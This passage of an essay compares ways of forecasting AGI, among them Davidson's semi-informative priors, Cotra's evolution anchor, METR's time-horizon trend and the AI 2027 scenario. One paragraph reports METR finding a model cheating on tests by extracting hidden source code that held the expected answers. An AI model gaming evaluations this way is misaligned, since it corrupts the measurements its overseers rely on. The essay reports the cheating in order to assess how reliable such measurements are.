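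| AlexNet (2012) | Yes: label photographs | Partly: old methods, with details settled by trial | Partly: a few believers expected success, but not most of the field |
| Transformer (2017) | Yes: better and faster translation | Partly: attention was known to work, but not on its own | No: its uses spread far beyond translation |
| Shazeer's variants (2020) | Yes: a lower loss | No | No |
| Chinchilla (2022) | Yes: a better model for the same compute | Yes: a fitted scaling law | Yes for loss, partly for skills |
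| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes for loss, loosely for skills | Yes for the scaling | Yes for loss, only for some skills |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (from 2024) | Yes: solve problems a program can check | Partly: researchers found good recipes by trial | Partly: over short extrapolations, on similar problems |

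## What forecast follows if AI research is treated as search?

Someone who thinks of AI research as search can forecast AGI without knowing anything about neural networks. They need only a guess at how likely each trial was to succeed when the search began, and the number of trials that have failed so far.

Tom Davidson made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and who learns once a year how many people are working on AI, how much compute they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

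By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with Holden Karnofsky's. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that powerful AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

The person in isolation has never heard of AlexNet or GPT-3. Davidson left such things out on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust with whatever they believed about the technology. He used the formula for a search with an unknown chance of success, which needs four inputs:

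- the first-trial probability
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how slowly failures lower the estimate
- the date when the count begins
- the definition of a trial

He mostly used one virtual success and counted trials from 1956. The first-trial probability affects the forecast most, and it was the input he had the least evidence for.

### Four reference classes

Davidson treated each calendar year of serious research as one trial. To choose the probability of success in the first trial, he looked for past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

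| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
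| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He listed 11 ambitious technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. At face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a chance of about 10% for AGI by 2036. But every technology on the list succeeded, so the median doesn't account for fields where researchers tried and failed. AGI may also be harder than most of the 11. The cautious figure of 1/300 allows for both problems and gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years.

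Davidson assumed that history contains only two technologies that transformed the whole of society, and that the yearly chance of another is proportional to how fast technology is advancing. These assumptions give a yearly chance of 1/130. AGI is only one of the technologies that could come next, so its chance must be lower than that.

Davidson checked the method against technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If a serious research effort were enough to justify a high yearly chance of AGI, it would also justify a high chance of success for other ambitious projects, and the method would then predict many world-changing inventions. Davidson assumed that ten such projects were under way and that the expected number of successes in a decade was less than 0.5.

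Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without deliberately choosing hard ones, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested quite different classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of these. A forecaster who put AGI among the ancient ambitions would presumably start with a much lower probability than one who put it among the 11 technologies, and neither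 could show mathematically that their choice was better.

### One result worked by hand

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing in every one of the sixteen years to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

That gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. (Epoch AI's explanation of the report mistakenly gives 4%, the result of the calculation, as the first-trial probability.) Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, would give 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

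With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures lower the forecast by less than one percentage point. Without them, the chance of success in sixteen years would be 16/315, or 5.1%. The effect is small because someone who expects a search to take about three centuries isn't surprised when it fails for 64 years. With the failures included, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1.5% for 2036, and 1/100 gives 8.9%. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance very low must have expected from the outset that AGI would take many centuries, because the failures alone don't justify such a low estimate.

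Changing the start date or the number of virtual successes also makes little difference at 1/300. Assuming half a virtual success, which makes each failure count for more, gives 3.6%. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%.

The search could be said to have begun in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to make their work easier. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the chance by 2036 is only 0.2%. But technology advanced so slowly in ancient times that those years should count for much less than modern ones. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, which raises the chance by 2036 to about 3%.

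### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which a thousand people work on AI probably offers less chance of success than a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he assumed that his calendar-year estimate suited a field growing at that rate. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about 2.5 times the usual number of trials. The 64 years of failure become 160 and the next sixteen become 40:

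1 − (299 + 160)/(299 + 160 + 40) ≈ 8%

The extra growth adds to both the failures and the remaining chances, but at a first-trial probability this low the chances matter more.

He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system so far. This definition needs its own first-trial probability, which he estimated in several ways. The most exotic assumes an even chance of AGI by the time someone trains a system with as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since they evolved, roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. The count of trials starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about what a human brain does in two weeks, because developers would surely have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults.

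This result can be checked by hand too, by counting in factors of ten. There are 20 between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so about 2.5 of the 20 had already failed. Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The largest training run would then be 3.3 factors of ten bigger than GPT-3's if developers spent $100 million on it, and 6.3 bigger if they spent $100 billion:

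$100 million: 1 − 22.5/(22.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

$100 billion: 1 − 22.5/(22.5 + 6.3) ≈ 22%

Another method spreads an 80% chance evenly over the same 20 factors of ten, 4% for each. Failure then has the opposite effect, because once the first few factors of ten have passed without success, the same probability is spread over fewer remaining ones and the chance for each rises. This gives 15% or 29%, depending on spending. People who believe that some amount of compute will very probably be enough should become more hopeful as they approach that ceiling, much as a designer does near the end of a list of tasks, while people who don't believe in a ceiling should become less hopeful.

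Averaging his four routes and the two levels of spending, Davidson arrived at 15%.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Weighted mixture | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central mixture, he gave each definition a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI notes that the forecast's median date is after 2100.

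### The same sum at the end of 2026

Suppose nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026. There will then have been 70 failed years, with ten left until 2036. Starting from 1/300 again, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

1 − (299 + 70)/(299 + 80) = 1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

The probability was 4.2% in 2020 and has fallen almost entirely because the deadline is closer. For the next ten years, the formula gave 2.68% in 2020 and gives 2.64% at the end of 2026. The median date for AGI moves from 2383 to 2395.

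In those six years AI systems went from writing plausible paragraphs to writing working programs and solving competition mathematics. None of this affects the calculation, which records only whether AGI exists. If AGI needed ten discoveries, the forecast after six years would be the same whether the field had made nine of them or none.

The omission is worse when the formula counts compute. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. That is about 420 successive increases of 1%, and since GPT-4 wasn't AGI, the formula counts them all as failures. Compute also grew much faster than in Davidson's lower scenario, where the largest run of 2036 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outside researchers estimate that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. The failures that Davidson had spread over sixteen years occurred in about five,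 along with most of the progress that makes people expect AGI soon.

Davidson acknowledged that his method ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were plainly far from AGI. He wrote that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By 2026 the same omission could easily make the figures too low.

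Bayes' rule shows how much the missing evidence could change the forecast. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds rise to 10 to 37, a chance of 21%. If the progress is only three times as likely, the chance is about 7.5%. People who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about this multiplier, which can't be determined by counting failures.

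### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that the formula wrongly treats research as a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many necessary steps were missing, yet the formula gives the first year the highest chance of success. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, discussed this assumption with Davidson.

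He tested it with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, adjusted so that they also gave a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. Requiring two achievements raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The forecasts rise because AGI is unlikely in the early years in these models, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones.

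The agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Davidson also calculated the chances for a forecaster who does know. Using Laplace's generous rule for each achievement, the chance by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, but only 0.2³, or 0.8%, if three independent ones are. So the shape of the model matters little to the person in isolation but a great deal to anyone who can say what today's systems lack. The 0.8% figure also depends on the three achievements being independent. If one new method could supply all of them, as the transformer served both translation and protein folding, the chance would be much closer to 20%.

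Davidson rejected Laplace's rule partly because its first-trial probability gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. In the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that the people at Dartmouth really were that optimistic. In their proposal, they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

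But a significant advance on one of those problems falls far short of AGI, and Davidson doubted that the participants would have given AGI even odds of arriving within a year. If they had, he thought they would have been wrong, because even the quickest successes on his list took more than fifty years on average. He did agree that their optimism was some reason to start with a higher probability.

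Sempere also suspected that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because decades of work have failed to produce it. If that failure has already lowered the first-trial probability, it shouldn't lower the forecast again as 64 failed trials. Davidson answered that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate almost all labour. But he conceded that knowing the outcome might have influenced his range, in which case his numbers were too low. The objection is hard to answer fully because nobody choosing a first-trial probability today can forget what happened after 1956. Raising that probability from 1/300 to 1/100 doubles the forecast.

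Sempere and Davidson also disagreed about how much Laplace's rule exaggerates the chance of AGI. If AGI does not arrive before the end of 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance that it will arrive in the following eight years. Sempere pointed out that this is well within Davidson's range of 1 to 18%. Davidson replied that his central figure would have fallen to about 4% by then, so the 10% should be compared with that.

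His best argument against Laplace's rule involves the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone gives that a 20% chance and otherwise uses the rule. The rule assigns such a high probability to early success that, after 64 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible climbs above 90% and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2%. Starting from 1/100 is less optimistic about progress after 1956 but now gives a higher forecast, because the same failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible only to 29%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.3%.

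Another reader of the post said the method should work equally well for mind reading or for medicine that outpaces ageing, and Davidson agreed. In the report, he considers stranger cases, such as the philosopher's stone. He would give these a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a larger chance of being impossible, whereas the human brain already shows that general intelligence can exist.

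That defence works for the philosopher's stone, but the method is worse at distinguishing similar goals. Davidson admits that small changes in the definition of AGI might not change his inputs at all. Someone forecasting a particular capability advance, such as a system that can run a company, would get much the same answer for an easier version as for a harder one.

### Evolution as undirected search

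The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate of the computation evolution took to produce human intelligence. Evolution is the largest known search, and it is undirected. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and the animals that leave more offspring pass theirs on. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much computation developers might need if they had no better method.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, made the estimate in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) She took a typical animal in this history to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, and multiplied three rough figures:

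10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 10⁴¹ FLOP

Animals with neurons have existed for somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years). Any of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The total covers only nervous systems, and a computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could take far more computation.

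Cotra treated this estimate as a soft upper limit. Most of evolution's trials had little to do with intelligence, because animals also survived by resisting disease, digesting new foods or growing thicker shells. Developers can select for intelligence directly, and they can calculate which changes will improve a network, whereas mutations are random. They should therefore need less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP that evolution used. Cotra gave this estimate only 10% weight and put most of the rest on much smaller estimates based on the size of the brain. Together, the estimates gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

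Davidson used the same number more cautiously, as a midpoint instead of an upper limit. He gave only an even chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The argument for a ceiling assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence if it ran again. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can infer this just from the fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth. Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one suitable planet in a thousand, everyone who asked the question would live on a planet where it had. A developer who reran evolution would then need about a thousand runs on average, raising the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If the true figure were one planet in a trillion, the total would be 10⁵³ FLOP.

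Octopuses and crows provide some evidence that avoids this selection effect. They can solve fairly difficult puzzles, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Humans would be here to ask the question whether or not these animals had become clever, so their cleverness suggests that evolution reaches that level fairly easily once animals have neurons. It is much weaker evidence about how easily neurons evolve, or how easily clever animals evolve into people who do science, which has happened only once. How much to correct for the selection effect also depends on what people may infer from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute.

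Sempere raised a similar worry about the 64 failures. If early AGI had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count them, so the long run of failures may be weaker evidence that AGI is hard than it appears. This correction matters only if early AGI would probably have been fatal. Even ignoring the failures altogether would change little, because they lower Davidson's central calendar-year figure by less than a percentage point.

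### Yudkowsky's attack and Alexander's review

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that forecasters had tried it before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, worked out when a computer would match it, and expected human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a total for one is no useful guide to the other. He compared the approach to forecasting AGI by asking when computers will use as much electricity as a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In his view, the compute AGI needs depends on methods nobody has invented yet, and each new method lowers it. He suspected that Cotra's median was too late.

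Karnofsky replied that the estimates were most useful for setting bounds on the date, not for pinpointing it. That is a fair defense of the evolution estimate, because rerunning evolution is a method that has worked once, whereas the brain's use of twenty watts has no connection with how hard it is to invent a mind. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against Cotra's median, which depends on how fast methods improve. A bound as high as 10⁴¹ FLOP also rules out almost none of the dates people argue about.

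Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's report in 2026. He thought its emphasis on compute had held up well but its median forecast now looked much too late, mainly because algorithms had improved faster than she assumed. Cotra had expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which would reduce it by a factor of 13 to 45 over eleven years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the reduction for language models from 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

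The comparison favours Yudkowsky, who had said that better methods would upset the calculation, though some of that 22,000 probably reflects larger budgets rather than new ideas. No one has yet built the system Cotra was forecasting, so Alexander was judging her date against what informed people expected in 2026, and they could be wrong too.

### How far current systems are below the ceiling

Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about one 200-trillionth of Cotra's total for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP. Developers may have trained larger systems since, but a run twenty times the size would still fall short by a factor of 10 trillion. If the largest run grew fourfold every year from Grok 4, roughly the recent pace, reaching Cotra's total would take about 24 years. Long before then, a single run would cost more than the world could afford unless computing became vastly cheaper.

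The ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough compute to reach AGI, but the amount needed could be anywhere below it, so the ceiling doesn't measure the distance to AGI. If AGI took 10²⁸ FLOP, the ceiling would still be 10⁴¹.

The gap does show that AI developers aren't searching the way evolution did. With a tiny fraction of the computation, they have built systems that write programs and prove theorems, which no animal but humans can do. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because evolution's total includes every animal that died without offspring, while Grok 4's figure leaves out the field's failed experiments. But even if those experiments used ten thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's final run, evolution's total would still be 20 billion times the field's.

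Language models also learn from text that people wrote, and evolution had to produce those people first. A model that learns arithmetic from textbooks is copying the results of a much longer search, so we can't use the small amount of computation it needs to estimate how much it would take to discover arithmetic from nothing. The reduction in computation may therefore be largest for skills that people have already written down, and much smaller for advances that require something nobody has yet worked out.

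## What forecast follows if AI research is treated as engineering?

Forecasters who treat AI research as engineering estimate how much work is left and how quickly it is getting done, as an engineer would to set a completion date. They choose a measurable milestone, extend the current trend until it reaches that milestone, and add time for difficulties the measurement leaves out. Several forecasters who extend trends expect AI systems to outdo human AI researchers in 2027 or 2028, whereas Davidson's count of failed trials put the median date for AGI after 2100.

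### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts have relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where the length is the time a human expert needs. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a collection of software tasks. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that can be written as

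*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*P* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a person takes, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply a *β* of 1, so the model would complete only about 9% of tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the model itself may finish a two-day task in minutes.

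The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace may have quickened in 2024. Later measurements supported this. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

### From sixteen hours to a month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 if each doubling takes four months and in spring 2028 if each takes seven. The same calculation gives dates for harder milestones.

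| Milestone | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, half the time | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of the time | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Year-long tasks, half the time | 7.0 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The starting value is uncertain because "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. If the true figure was 32 hours, every 50% date in the table moves one doubling time earlier.

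Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The trend might also slow down. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once, and after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

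METR addressed part of the problem in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

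### How far real work falls short of the tests

A model's horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on easily checked work, but only five to eight hours on a company's ordinary work.

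Forecasters can easily allow for a constant shortfall. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, a delay of about six months at the faster pace. Redwood Research saw no sign that this shortfall was growing rapidly.

Naam thinks the gap is far larger and is growing. He used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the systems could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If we start from 16 minutes in October 2026, month-long tasks are 9.3 doublings away. AI would reach them in late 2029 if task length doubles every four months, and in spring 2032 if it doubles every seven.

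Part of this gap comes from whose time people count. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. He also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short time to judge a trend. As the systems improve, staff may also give them harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

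### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, a leading company fully automates its coding in 2027 and later that year reaches superintelligence, or AI far better than people at every cognitive task. The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers.

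One of the supporting forecasts used a method called "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters estimated when AI systems would master RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research problems that take an expert about a day. They then listed ways that real projects are harder, such as lasting longer, involving much more code, and having no automatic score. They estimated how long it would take to close each gap, added up the times, and adjusted for AI speeding up the work along the way.

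This is the design model's list of remaining tasks, with guesses for the durations. Adding up such guesses can easily give too short a total. Suppose there are six gaps, each with a median of four months and a one-in-ten chance of taking over sixteen. The six medians add up to two years. But closing a gap can take a year or more longer than the median and at most four months less, so the median for the total is about three years (if the durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If researchers could work on all six gaps at the same time, the median would be only about fifteen months.

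FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write this forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argue in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* that experiments can take weeks or months to produce a result, however fast the coder is, and that engineers also need to know a great deal about their organisation and colleagues. They add that AI companies might prefer selling products to spending most of their resources on automating research, and that a longer wait gives governments more time to step in.

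FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found light support for this view. Only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on speeding up its own research, and the other forecasters' medians had moved later, to 2029 for Kokotajlo and about 2032 for Eli Lifland. FutureSearch also cited Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought coding agents would need about a decade and said the bottleneck was "actually making it work". But it conceded that if AI transformed the world in 2029 or 2032, its co-authors' forecasts would have been more accurate than its own.

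The point about commercial incentives looks weaker now, because companies can also make money from tools that speed up research. By April 2026, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

### How the scenario has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the scenario's year of rapid change between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, that year begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both figures by 0.75 gives 28 and 44 months, so the period would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

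The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The authors themselves estimated that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's figure.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in April. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he now thought such a system needed an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or about six months.

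By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing of the method's "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would keep getting shorter. A horizon of one working year is nine doublings from 4 hours, which would take three years at a steady four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those nine take only about two years. All future doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon. The update therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives their engineers.

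A larger change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

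Their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report, so either the model or the estimate is badly wrong. The agreement among the extrapolations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

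In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now catching up with evidence that had been public for months.

### A builder's schedule and a panel's median

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail completely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it was still "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is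 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

A company building AI knows things that outside forecasters don't, and can move people and compute to meet a deadline. But OpenAI also chose the definition and judged the result. Meeting the first date is only limited evidence that it will meet the second, because people still choose the intern's problems, and models were weakest at that sort of judgement in METR's November tests.

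*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median year for superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although the median forecast for the combined question could differ.

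| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's definition of AGI requires outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one. That explains only some of the difference, because Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to the institute's, will arrive before 2028. They expect automated researchers to supply the missing skills within months, and the panel evidently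 does not. The panel also answered before METR's November report.

### Can anyone schedule an insight?

A list of gaps includes only the difficulties someone has noticed. A 1933 list of the gaps in building a nuclear bomb would have left out fission, which was discovered in 1938.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI is in a similar position. He thinks a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each brain design over an animal's lifetime, and people have found only a few. In his view, the success of language models is weak evidence that those few are enough. The models do poorly on truly novel problems and need far more data than people do. A person with all of the models' knowledge could do much that the models can't.

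He also distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it independently. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word. He says language models don't form concepts this way. People who expect AGI soon point out that AI systems keep mastering new tasks. Benson-Tilsen asks why that should continue until the systems can produce ideas of their own.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI, though he expects it to use deep learning of some kind. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten discussed another possible missing piece, the ability to keep learning from experience as a person does, which the researcher Steven Byrnes has emphasised. Models can't do this because developers freeze their weights before releasing them. Some commenters thought continual learning would require a new kind of system. Others suspected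 that companies have little reason to solve the problem while they replace their models every few months.

### Demski's answers

According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gave about a 50% chance that by 2029 there would be a general AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit. Demski first argued that language models had gone from writing like an elementary-school pupil (GPT-1, 2018) to writing like an undergraduate (GPT-4, 2023) and then a graduate student (Claude 3 Opus, 2024), so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that a halt near the human level would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument.

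Demski's stronger argument is that developers have changed their methods whenever the old ones approached a limit. A model that only imitates text can't do better than the people who wrote the text. When a model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, the limit rises to what people can recognise as good. When a program checks the answers, the model can learn ways of reasoning that nobody demonstrated or rated. Developers made both changes within about two years, and Demski saw no reason to expect such changes to stop.

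An attendee at an earlier debate between the two men objected that this was a game of whack-a-mole. An optimist can suggest a repair for every shortcoming a sceptic names, but there will be others that nobody has named. Demski answered that AI developers can try again each time they miss, and that they need to fix only enough for AI systems to take over the repairs.

The first part of that answer makes the work sound more like a search than a project with a schedule. Unlimited attempts make eventual success more likely, but the number needed is still unknown. The second part depends on whether AI systems can do research before they have the ability that Benson-Tilsen thinks they lack.

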